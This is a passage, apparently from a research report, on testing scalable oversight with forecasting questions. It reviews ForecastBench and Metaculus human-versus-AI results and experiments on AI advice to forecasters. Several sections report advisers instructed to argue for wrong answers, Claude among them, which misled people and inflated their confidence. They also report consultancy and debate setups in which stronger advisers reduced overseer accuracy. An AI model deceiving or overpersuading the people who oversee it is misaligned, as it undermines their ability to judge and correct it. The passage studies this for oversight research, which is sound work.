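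The share of the gap that advice closes becomes unreliable when the adviser is barely better than the overseer. If the adviser's own forecasts scored 0.20, the gap would be only 0.01, and a chance change of 0.005 in the advised score would move the share by 50 percentage points. Experimenters should therefore report the gain in Brier score too.

### Market prices and superforecasters

Reference forecasts, such as market prices, provide an outside standard for judging the advised overseers. If the overseers score 0.18 and market prices score 0.16, where lower is better, the advice has helped, but the overseers would have scored better by using the market price. Experimenters should use the price from when the forecasts are frozen, since a later price would reflect news that the overseers could not have seen.

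An overseer who scores 0.21 alone can improve to 0.16 by copying the market price as the second forecast, which closes 83% of the gap. Liu and colleagues banned web searches and AI tools and threatened to exclude participants who used them, but such a rule is hard to enforce online. Experimenters can supervise overseers in person or choose questions that have no market. They can also check the group without an adviser. If its second forecasts move sharply towards the market price, people are probably copying. A single forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster may reach a similar figure independently.

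The adviser may also copy the market price if it has web access. This could greatly improve the overseer's forecast even though the adviser contributed no reasoning. Experimenters can prevent this by removing prices from the evidence file and limiting the adviser to that file.

The median forecast of several superforecasters is harder to copy because experimenters can keep it private. It also works for questions without a market. But the superforecasters have to read the same file and answer within the same few days, which is expensive for hundreds of questions. Using a random subset of the questions would cost less but make the comparison less precise.

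A question may also be unsuitable if its reference is excellent. Bosse and colleagues argue that nobody should expect to beat efficient market prices consistently. Their example of a question that doesn't reward skill is whether a company's shares will pass a certain price. If neither the adviser nor the overseer can improve on the reference, the question can't show whether one helped the other.

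### Ambiguous, cancelled and wrongly resolved questions

Based on the expert's check of 100 questions, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of their 1,499 questions were sound and that their system resolved about 95% correctly. Three of the 100 needed cancelling, so the cancellation rate for the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. The researchers compare their questions favourably with those on Metaculus, where people write the questions and about 8% are cancelled, but a sample of 100 is too small to firmly establish that advantage.

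An ambiguous question can make people who agree appear to disagree. Suppose a question asks only whether the bank will "cut rates by 31 January". An overseer who goes by the date a cut takes effect might say 10%, while an adviser who goes by the date it is announced says 80%. They might agree completely about the economy, but the experiment would record a 70-point disagreement. If the bank then announced a cut on 28 January that took effect on 3 February, the score would depend on which reading the resolver chose.

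Cancelling questions at random only reduces the sample. An experimenter who needs 660 questions and expects to lose 8% would need to start with about 720. Cancellations caused by events are more damaging because they can bias the results. In the expert's sample, one question had to be cancelled because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Suppose 20 of 100 questions would have ended in a surprise, but five of those surprises also make their questions impossible to resolve. Only 15 of the remaining 95 questions, or 16%, then end in a surprise, so an adviser who always gave a 16% chance of surprise would look better calibrated than one who correctly gave 20%.

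Experimenters can also favour one method, even unintentionally, by cancelling questions on which it did badly. They should therefore write the rules for cancelling before the freeze and leave the decisions to people who haven't seen the forecasts.

Keeping faulty questions is no safer. The automated system cancelled only five of the 1,499, although the expert's check implies that nearly 60 should have been cancelled. The three copies of Gemini 3 Pro that did most of the resolving wouldn't have cancelled any. They also tended to treat an event as not having happened if a search found no report of it. On a question about American sanctions, for instance, they recorded the wrong answer because the event was easy to miss without searching an official database. Errors like this tend to favour advisers who argue for "no", and adding more questions won't remove the bias.

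An incorrectly recorded outcome also reverses the labels on the advisers, so the one who argued for the truth is counted as having misled the overseer. If a share $e$ of recorded outcomes is wrong at random, the measured agent score difference is the true difference multiplied by $1-2e$. An error rate of 2% therefore reduces the difference by 4%, and a rate of 10% reduces it by 20%.

Having several AI agents resolve each question catches some mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a differently prompted copy on about 100. An experimenter could have people resolve every question on which the agents aren't unanimous. Bosse and colleagues' set had 131 such questions. At an average of 13 minutes each, people would need about 28 hours to resolve them, compared with about 325 hours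 for the whole set. People should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers, because agents that make the same mistake won't disagree.

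## Have AI systems overtaken the people who would check them?

Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model, and for world events the natural experts are superforecasters. In 2024 they were clearly more accurate than any language model in the main public comparison. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, and the data were too limited to show which were better.

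### How ForecastBench works

The comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events such as elections. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with data from public databases. An example is whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

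The system Karger and colleagues describe adds new questions and records outcomes every night. Every two weeks it releases a set of questions, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer them. Each dataset question requires up to eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years away, so the results so far come mainly from the nearer dates. For each market question, forecasters also see the market's price from ten days before the deadline.

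The original design gave each forecast on an unresolved market question a provisional score, the squared distance from the latest market price or crowd forecast. Like an answer key, this score can penalize someone for knowing more than the source it relies on. Suppose the market says 60% and a better-informed forecaster says 90%. The forecaster's provisional score is 0.09, while someone who copied the market gets a perfect 0. If the event happens, the final scores are 0.01 for the forecaster and 0.16 for the copier.

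The human baseline dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters took part in a survey of 200 questions. Their median forecast was significantly more accurate than the best of 17 language models. Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were only about as accurate as the median forecast in a survey of the general public.

### The claim of parity

In February 2026 the median superforecaster in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI systems to beat this baseline by 2028. That July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning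 before it produces a probability.

Cassi's p-value was 0.41, and those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so chance could easily explain the gaps. The forecasters may still differ, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The Institute acknowledged that the margins of error overlapped substantially and concluded that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

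On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. Another 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

AI systems have lost preliminary leads before. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped back below by April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but such reversals are to be expected when many systems compete and luck helps decide which come top. A respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had warned before the parity claim that, with enough attempts, some system would eventually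 beat the baseline by chance. Seventeen submissions succeeding at once is harder to attribute to luck, but they aren't 17 independent successes, since the top three came from one company and probably share many of their errors.

### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. This is a problem because the people and the recent AI systems answered different questions, so luck affected their scores differently. The age of the human forecasts isn't a problem in itself, since nothing suggests that superforecasters have become much better or worse at forecasting unaided.

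The forum post *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions from one round, while AI entries have up to 3,076 from 33 rounds. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's on the same questions was 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. Cassi, an AI entry, beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions. The two advantages differ by less than 0.005, but the superforecasters' true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.035.

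The post adjusted for how close each market price was to 50%, in case the superforecasters happened to get questions on which the market was unusually easy or hard to beat. Their advantage barely changed, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The small number of resolved questions with human forecasts is therefore a more serious weakness than the mix of questions.

The headline index makes the comparison look less stable than it is. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and couldn't change. ForecastBench calculates the index by combining each forecaster's advantage over the market with the market's average error on the whole pool of questions. That average error rose, so the index fell. Percentages based on these figures shift too. In April, Good Judgment converted the index back to Brier scores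 and said that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the same 0.02 gap in Brier scores, the AI system's error would be only about a third larger on the August scale.

Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites randomised trials in which teams forecast better than individuals. The baseline may therefore understate what an organised team could do. But the baseline is already a median of many people's forecasts, which cancels some individual errors. One reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post thought the comparison unfair to AI because it set a single model against a crowd. Systems such as Cassi's now combine several models, which makes the comparison more even.

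The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment would prefer a continuous contest with updated forecasts, because another one-off round will go out of date as the last one did. Even a one-off round would be a large improvement for now if people and current AI systems answered the same questions.

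### Matches on the same questions

Metaculus already runs contests of this kind. A team of ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, answers some of the same questions as a team of the ten best bots, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The score below is based on the logarithmic rule, and a negative number means the bot team did worse than the Pros.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% margin of error |
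|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6, as implied by the p-value |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, for example 57% instead of 70%. A score of −1.3 means a probability about 1% lower.

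For the first four seasons, the bots showed no clear sign of catching up. Good Judgment was relying on these results when it wrote in July 2026 that the Pros had won every match by a large margin. Wilson (2026) published the spring results on 2 September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. In Metaculus's full analysis, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were close.

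The summer match, reported on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), was even closer, with a p-value of 0.935. The implied margin of error still leaves room for either team to be about six points better, so the result does not prove a tie.

Individual Pros kept more of an advantage. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than the team result. The individual rankings still matter for experiments because these usually have one overseer per question rather than a team of ten.

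AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. The best AI system in the spring cup had finished third. The cup is open to everyone, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters. The scoring also favours programs that can update whenever news breaks, because it awards the most points to those who are closest to the truth for longest. Each cup covers only four months, so the results can't show how well people or AI systems would do over several years.

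Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. An experimenter doesn't need a large budget to get an adviser at this level.

### Breadth and speed, or judgment?

An AI system may forecast well because it finds more evidence than a person could, or because it draws better conclusions from the same evidence. If it found an election result in a document that nobody else read, an overseer can check the document. But the overseer may have no source to check if the system's advantage lies in how it weighs facts that everyone knows.

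*Telling the Future*, a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI's advantage is mainly speed and breadth. It estimates that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The newsletter argues that people often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long, so a system that can do the analysis needs less judgment.

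The way the leading systems are built fits this account. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes them as usually ordinary frontier models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. In the spring match, the bot team was ahead of the Pros on numerical questions but behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. That would make sense if bots were especially good at working through data, but there were only 21 numerical questions.

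The strongest evidence about judgment comes from market questions, because everyone starts with the same good forecast, the market price, and has to improve on it. ForecastBench ran its own simple models on identical questions with and without the price. Their typical index was 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% to everything, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. These models lacked the search tools that the leading entrants had, so the result shows how much a price can add to a score, but not how the best systems reason.

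*The copier line* found no entrant that reliably beat the market after correcting for the 527 tests it ran. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. The post argues that these two should be judged without the correction because others had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the baseline from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

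The test was also harder than the post's summary suggests. It compared entrants with the market price on the day forecasts were due, but gave them a price from ten days earlier. On the questions where both prices are known, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so an entrant that matched the price it was given would appear to lose to the market by 0.0076. That comparison is reasonable for systems that can look up the latest price, but the post hasn't ruled out that some entrants beat the price they were given.

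Some entries may mostly copy the market. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and 67% of one anonymous entry's forecasts in the August analysis were within half a percentage point of a market price. But about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. On a question priced at 1%, forecasters who never looked at the market might easily give nearly the same number. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least some used them in their reasoning.

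Good Judgment's other evidence is a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. By its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut came, and the superforecasters' Brier score on that question was better than the market's by less than 0.01. The bank makes only about eight such decisions a year, so a few of them can't establish better judgment. The test also used past decisions, which risks leakage.

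The evidence suggests that the AI systems have progressed mainly through breadth and speed, though good judgment may also have contributed. None of these contests both gave people and AI systems the same fixed set of evidence and withheld the market price. An experiment that did both could measure how much of the gap remains when neither side can search for more evidence.

### Predicting the results of experiments

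Results are mixed on whether AI systems predict scientific findings better than specialists, who might be expected to keep their lead in their own fields longer than superforecasters, who are generalists. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test of picking a paper's original abstract over a version with altered results. Language models picked the original 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. The researchers counted the version to which a model assigned the higher probability as its answer, so an overseer would have had no argument to question. BrainBench is also a backtest, because the papers already existed, and the models tested are now several generations old.

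*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to the work that AI developers may want to automate, predicting which of two research ideas would perform better when tested. On 45 pairs, a specially tuned system was right 64.4% of the time (29 pairs), and the majority vote of human experts was right 48.9% of the time (22 pairs). Random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, so the system probably had some skill, though the study is too small to show how much. The experts did no better than chance. If that held more widely, developers would gain very little from having researchers approve AI agents' ideas before the ideas are tested.

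On *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of predicting the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, experts were better than models at judging which results they could predict. Their overall accuracy was only about 20%, within the range of the models they were compared with. But they were right about 80% of the time on the experiments they considered most predictable and about 5% of the time on the least predictable, while the models' accuracy hardly changed with their stated confidence. An overseer with this ability could keep their own answer when they had good reason to and consider a model's advice on the rest. But they couldn't use it to tell whether the advice was right, because knowing the limits of your own knowledge doesn't mean you can recognise a model's mistakes.

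### When nobody ranks above the adviser

Suppose the adviser gives an 80% chance of a European interest-rate cut and the median of a group of superforecasters is 65%. In 2024 an experimenter could reasonably have taken the 15-point difference as a sign that the adviser was wrong. But if both have equally good records, the difference doesn't show which is mistaken. The experimenter then can't use the superforecasters' median as a provisional answer key, and can only check who was right against the outcomes of hundreds of questions.

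Superforecasters can still be useful as equals. Let the adviser's and the superforecasters' forecasts each have an average squared error of 0.02, measured from the true probability, and let their errors be unbiased with a correlation of $\rho$. The average of the two forecasts then has an error of

$$0.02 \times \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

If the errors are unrelated, averaging halves the error to 0.01. If the correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both forecasts relied on the same news and market price, the error falls only to 0.018. People can therefore improve an AI forecast more when they have different evidence or reason differently from the model.

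People may also remain ahead on less familiar kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, accepts that AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions but doubts that they do so on conditional ones, such as whether unemployment will fall if the central bank cuts rates. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, but had no current measurement to support this.

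Decision-makers often need answers to conditional questions. A developer choosing whether to adopt a safety measure would want forecasts of what will happen if it does and if it doesn't. Only one of those forecasts can be compared with an outcome, because the developer can't make both choices.

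## Do people judge better with AI advice when nobody knows the answer?

Even an excellent AI adviser is useful for oversight only if people judge better with its help. The few experiments on unresolved questions suggest that AI advice can improve people's forecasts. The evidence that people can tell good advice from bad is much weaker, and no experiment seems to have tested debate.

### A good adviser and a bad one

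*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 experiment in which 991 people forecast six numbers that would become known about five weeks later. Each person was randomly assigned one of three chatbots. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, without web access. The good adviser was instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters, and the bad one to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group got an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

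The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, trimmed the most extreme errors, and divided by the spread of the control group's errors so they could average across questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good adviser (24% lower), and 0.64 with the bad one (28% lower). Chance could easily explain the difference between the two advisers.

The good adviser was nevertheless the better forecaster. When the researchers asked both advisers the six questions directly, the good adviser's answers were closer to the outcome on every one.

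| Quantity | Good adviser's own forecast | Bad adviser's own forecast | Control group's error | Error with good adviser | Error with bad adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport-stock index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
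| Commercial flights in one day | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

People with the good adviser and people with the bad adviser each did better on three of the six questions. On the flights question, the bad adviser's own forecast was much worse than the good adviser's, but its users' average error was only a fifth as large as that of the good adviser's users. An adviser can give a different figure in conversation than when asked a single direct question, so its own forecast is only a rough guide to what its users read.

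### The bitcoin question

The question asked for the hash rate, the computing power on bitcoin's network, in trillions of calculations per second. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people instead gave bitcoin's price in dollars, a far smaller number. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher in the group with the bad adviser. That adviser tended to overestimate everything, and high figures happened to be closer to the truth on this question.

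Without the bitcoin question, the good adviser reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, with a p-value of 0.024 for the difference. The researchers decided to try excluding the question after seeing the data. It is reasonable to drop a question because of widespread confusion, but only five are left. The p-value also accounts only for variation between people, and having 991 people doesn't make up for having so few outcomes.

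The researchers also compared the groups using medians, which a few wild guesses hardly affect. Without the bitcoin question, the error on this measure was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the good adviser and 0.28 with the bad one. The bad adviser improved the average but worsened the median, probably because it kept some people from guessing wildly while pulling others away from sensible estimates. If so, it would hurt rather than help an overseer who already has a reasonable estimate.

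### What the similar gains mean

The good and bad advisers may have helped about equally because people noticed the bad advice and discounted it. Or people may have had so little idea of the right figure that almost any number from a capable model was an improvement. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment doesn't isolate what caused the gain. Nobody gave a forecast before consulting their adviser, so the researchers can't measure how far each person's forecast moved or in which direction. People also never had to choose between the two advisers, because nobody saw both.

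The experiment also had no group without AI. Schoenegger and colleagues gave every group a chatbot so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of extra engagement with the questions for a benefit of the advice. The 24% and 28% improvements are therefore relative to people with a weak assistant, and the experiment can't show how much better people did than they would have done alone. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves open whether AI assistance could make unaided forecasters worse.

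The overconfident adviser was also a mild test of oversight, because it had poor forecasting habits but no goal of leading anyone to a particular wrong answer.

### Advisers told to mislead

Liu and colleagues came closer to that harder test. Their quiz drew partly on 18 questions about events two weeks away, such as whether the American stock market would be higher or whether it would rain in Phoenix. People took the quiz on 10 February 2025, and the researchers recorded the outcomes on 24 February. Each person exchanged messages with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer, so this was in effect a short consultancy. Some advisers were people, and the most persuasive of them earned a £10 bonus, which gave the human advisers a financial incentive to mislead whenever they were assigned the wrong answer.

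The answers to the forecasting questions weren't known yet, so the researchers told each adviser how the relevant figure had changed over the previous two weeks and treated the answer that matched this trend as correct. That answer later proved correct on 14 of the 18 questions.

Liu and colleagues report how often people gave the answer their adviser argued for, both for the whole quiz and without the forecasts. Forecasts made up a third of the quiz on average, so a little arithmetic gives an estimate for forecasts alone. When Claude argued for the wrong side, for example, people followed it 45.67% of the time overall and 39.99% of the time without forecasts. The rate on forecasts must have been about

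$$3 \times 45.67 - 2 \times 39.99 \approx 57\%.$$

| | Questions with known answers | Forecasts (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed Claude towards the correct or expected answer | 94% | 78% |
| Followed Claude away from it | 40% | 57% |
| Difference | 54 points | 21 points |

On forecasts, the side Claude argued for had much less effect on whether people followed it. The difference also fell with human advisers, from about 62 points to 26. One would expect this if people resist bad arguments mainly when they already know the answer.

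Misleading advice lowered accuracy less on forecasts, however. On questions with known answers, Claude raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by about 19 when it argued for the wrong one. On forecasts, the same calculation gives a rise of roughly 9 points and a fall of roughly 7. The fall was smaller partly because the unexpected answer turned out to be right on four of the 18 questions, so some people who followed misleading advice were right by luck. The forecast estimates rest on 18 outcomes from one fortnight, so they are only a first indication.

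The advice also made people more confident than it should have. Across the whole quiz, people working alone were 67% confident on average and people with Claude were 79% confident, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Claude hedged less than the human advisers and used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In an exploratory analysis, these emphatic words accounted for part of its persuasive advantage. This is a particular problem for forecasts, because an honest adviser often has to say an event is only 70% likely, and people may prefer one who sounds certain.

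As the quiz went on, people followed Claude's misleading advice less often, while the influence of its good advice did not fall significantly. But they could learn to distrust Claude from trivia questions they knew the answers to. In a test made up entirely of forecasts, nobody could catch the adviser this way until the outcomes were known. Experimenters could mix in some questions with known answers and see whether the suspicion people learn from them helps with forecasts.

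### Different ways of using an adviser

How people work with an AI adviser may matter as much as how good the adviser is. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study that used live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. People worked in teams of three, but each entered their own forecasts. The 35 people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147 (lower is better), while the four AI models used in the study averaged 0.055 on their own. The 42 people who could consult a model scored about 0.136 overall, and most of them would have scored far better by copying the model's forecasts.

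Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the model | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted its answer with little reasoning of their own | 24 | 0.104 |
| Checked a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

The people who checked a prior guess did worse than people with no AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Those who reasoned back and forth beat every model. They also came close to the market's score of 0.035, though Ming somewhat overstates the result by claiming they matched or exceeded it.

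If the result for prior guesses held up, it would count against any protocol that asks overseers to make a forecast before they see the advice. But there are several reasons for caution. Ming sorted people after the fact, so the groups may have differed in ability or motivation before they used the model. Teammates influenced one another, so the nine people were not nine independent cases. The questions had public market prices, so some of the best forecasters may have looked them up. People who supposedly adopted the model's answers scored worse than the weakest of the four models, which is hard to explain if they copied. And Ming excluded one participant for having a negative Brier score, which is impossible for a squared error and suggests a mistake in the data processing. Ming presents the findings as preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

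A separate group of 30 people used a model that responded with questions instead of answers. Those who would otherwise have copied its answers scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI. Withholding answers prevents people from deferring to the model, but it also removes most of the help a good adviser can give.

### When adding a person makes the forecast worse

If the adviser is much better than the overseer, combining their judgments can reduce accuracy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this on 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Over three days in late October and early November 2025, AI models and people predicted which projects would raise the most. The models and the people worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, and the researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive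 before the fundraising ended.

The models compared every pair of projects, and the researchers turned the results into rankings. The best model's ranking, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the money raised. Three investors with business-school training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and a ranking built from the choices of 346 managers scored 0.19. A combination of the best investor's ranking and Gemini's scored 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone.

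Simple averaging helps when two forecasters are about equally accurate, but it can hurt when they aren't. Let the adviser's forecasts have an average squared error of $a$ and the person's an error of $b$, both measured from the true probability. If the errors are unbiased and have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of the two forecasts has an error of

$$\frac{a + b + 2\rho\sqrt{ab}}{4}.$$

Suppose the adviser's error $a$ is 0.02 and the person's error $b$ is 0.05. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts has an error of 0.0175, so including the person's forecast still helps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of about 0.025, and the adviser would do better alone. Even with unrelated errors, an equally weighted average is worse than the adviser's forecast once the person's error is more than three times the adviser's.

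The venture study doesn't show that people who see an AI's forecasts make them worse, because the investors never saw Gemini's predictions. Csaszar and colleagues combined the rankings afterwards, and they note that people might still add something by working with a model interactively. An overseer can accept the adviser's answer on some projects and reject it on others, which averaging doesn't allow.

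Someone choosing a model in advance might not have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro either. It was the best of about 20 models on only 30 outcomes, and when the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.54 with the old one. In the first test, the average correlation across 19 of the models was 0.51, not far above the best investor's 0.45, so combining a typical model with a good investor might have helped, though nobody could have identified the good investor in advance.

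The managers were surprisingly good at picking the biggest successes. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's picks raised 50% as much. If an overseer only has to choose a few projects to fund, overall accuracy can be misleading about how useful their judgment is.

### Models that deliberate

Forecasts might improve more if advisers had to respond to one another's reasoning. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this with groups of three AI models on 202 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and revised its own. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

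Groups that combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly after deliberating. When all three models had the same information, their logarithmic score fell from 0.501 to 0.481, a 4% improvement (p = 0.017). When each had different information, the improvement was similar but less consistent (p = 0.18). Groups of three copies of one model did slightly worse after deliberating, though this could be chance. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of a model gain little from deliberating because they share the same biases.

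The evidence for even the small improvement is weak. The researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction would raise the p-value from 0.017 to about 0.07. The models' reasoning may also have contributed little to the gain. A model that sees two other forecasts can move towards their average without considering the arguments, and that alone can make the group's median more accurate. Showing the models only one another's numerical forecasts would test this explanation.

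The experiment was a backtest, since all the questions had resolved by the time the researchers analysed them. It had no overseer, and no model had to defend an assigned side, so it can't show whether a person would judge a forecast better after watching two advisers argue about it.

### The missing debate experiment

Liu and colleagues show that a single adviser can mislead people about the future. The main gap in the evidence is whether an opposing adviser would protect them, because no published experiment appears to have asked people to judge a debate about a question whose answer was still unknown.

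The closest evidence comes from questions with known answers, and most of it favours debate. In a 2023 reading comprehension experiment by Michael and colleagues, people who couldn't see the story chose the right answer 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people gained from debate but not from consultancy, although the AI overseers mostly didn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also found that human overseers were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, which would be especially valuable for forecasts.

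Consultancy may become riskier as advisers improve. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which consultants were assigned a side to argue. Overseers in that experiment agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues warn that using consultancy with weak overseers to train a model could reinforce the model's mistakes. They also found that when advisers could choose their own side, AI overseers accepted the adviser's choice less often in debate than in consultancy.

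These results may not carry over fully to unresolved questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that many of the errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. When a debate is about a story, an opponent can correct this by quoting the passage that settles the question. An opponent can also point out an inflation figure left out of an interest-rate forecast, but no figure settles what the central bank will do. Debate should therefore still help when an adviser hides evidence, but it may help less when both sides present the evidence fairly and disagree about how much weight to give it.

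Chance would also make any benefit harder to detect. Suppose overseers recognise the better-supported side of a forecasting question 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and that side turns out to be right 70% of the time. With debate, their measured accuracy would be

$$0.84 \times 0.7 + 0.16 \times 0.3 \approx 64\%,$$

and with consultancy it would be about 60%. The ten-point advantage shrinks to four. If every judgment concerned a separate question, an experiment with the usual 80% power would need about 260 judgments per method to detect the original ten-point difference, and about 2,300 to detect the four-point one. Using the same questions for both methods, and scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, could reduce that number. Six questions, or even 18, would still be far too few.

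## How long is the wait, and do short-range results carry over to long-range ones?

How often a team can improve an oversight method depends on how long its questions take to resolve. The team can test and revise the method about seven times a year if questions take 50 days, but only once if they take a year. If each revision removed a tenth of the method's remaining avoidable error, seven revisions would leave 48% of the original avoidable error, and one would leave 90%.

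In practice the team gets fewer rounds, because it also has to write questions, find overseers and check outcomes. Two weeks of this work per round would cut the number of rounds from seven to fewer than six. The team could instead start a new batch of questions every week, so that results arrive weekly after the first 50 days. That helps it compare designs it has already thought of, but it still has to wait 50 days for a design's results before it can use them to revise the design.

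### Tests that outlast their models

AI developers don't wait for the results either. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of language models' abilities. GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. From February 2024 to mid-2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. So if a 50-day test starts on the day a model takes the lead, the model will have lost the lead by the end of the test about half the time.

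A one-year test falls much further behind. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index when it came out in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in April 2026. That 11-point gap is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model from early 2025. An experimenter who gave overseers GPT-5 as their adviser and asked one-year questions would still have been waiting for outcomes when GPT-5.5 Pro came out.

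A model can stay in use after it loses the lead, and a good oversight method might work just as well with the next model, but that is hard to assume when the adviser's strength changes. In the 2024 consultancy experiment that Recchia and colleagues describe, stronger consultants made overseers less accurate. If the evidence is frozen and the overseers are AI models, experimenters can add a new model to a test already under way, but human overseers need new questions.

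### What a shorter horizon changes

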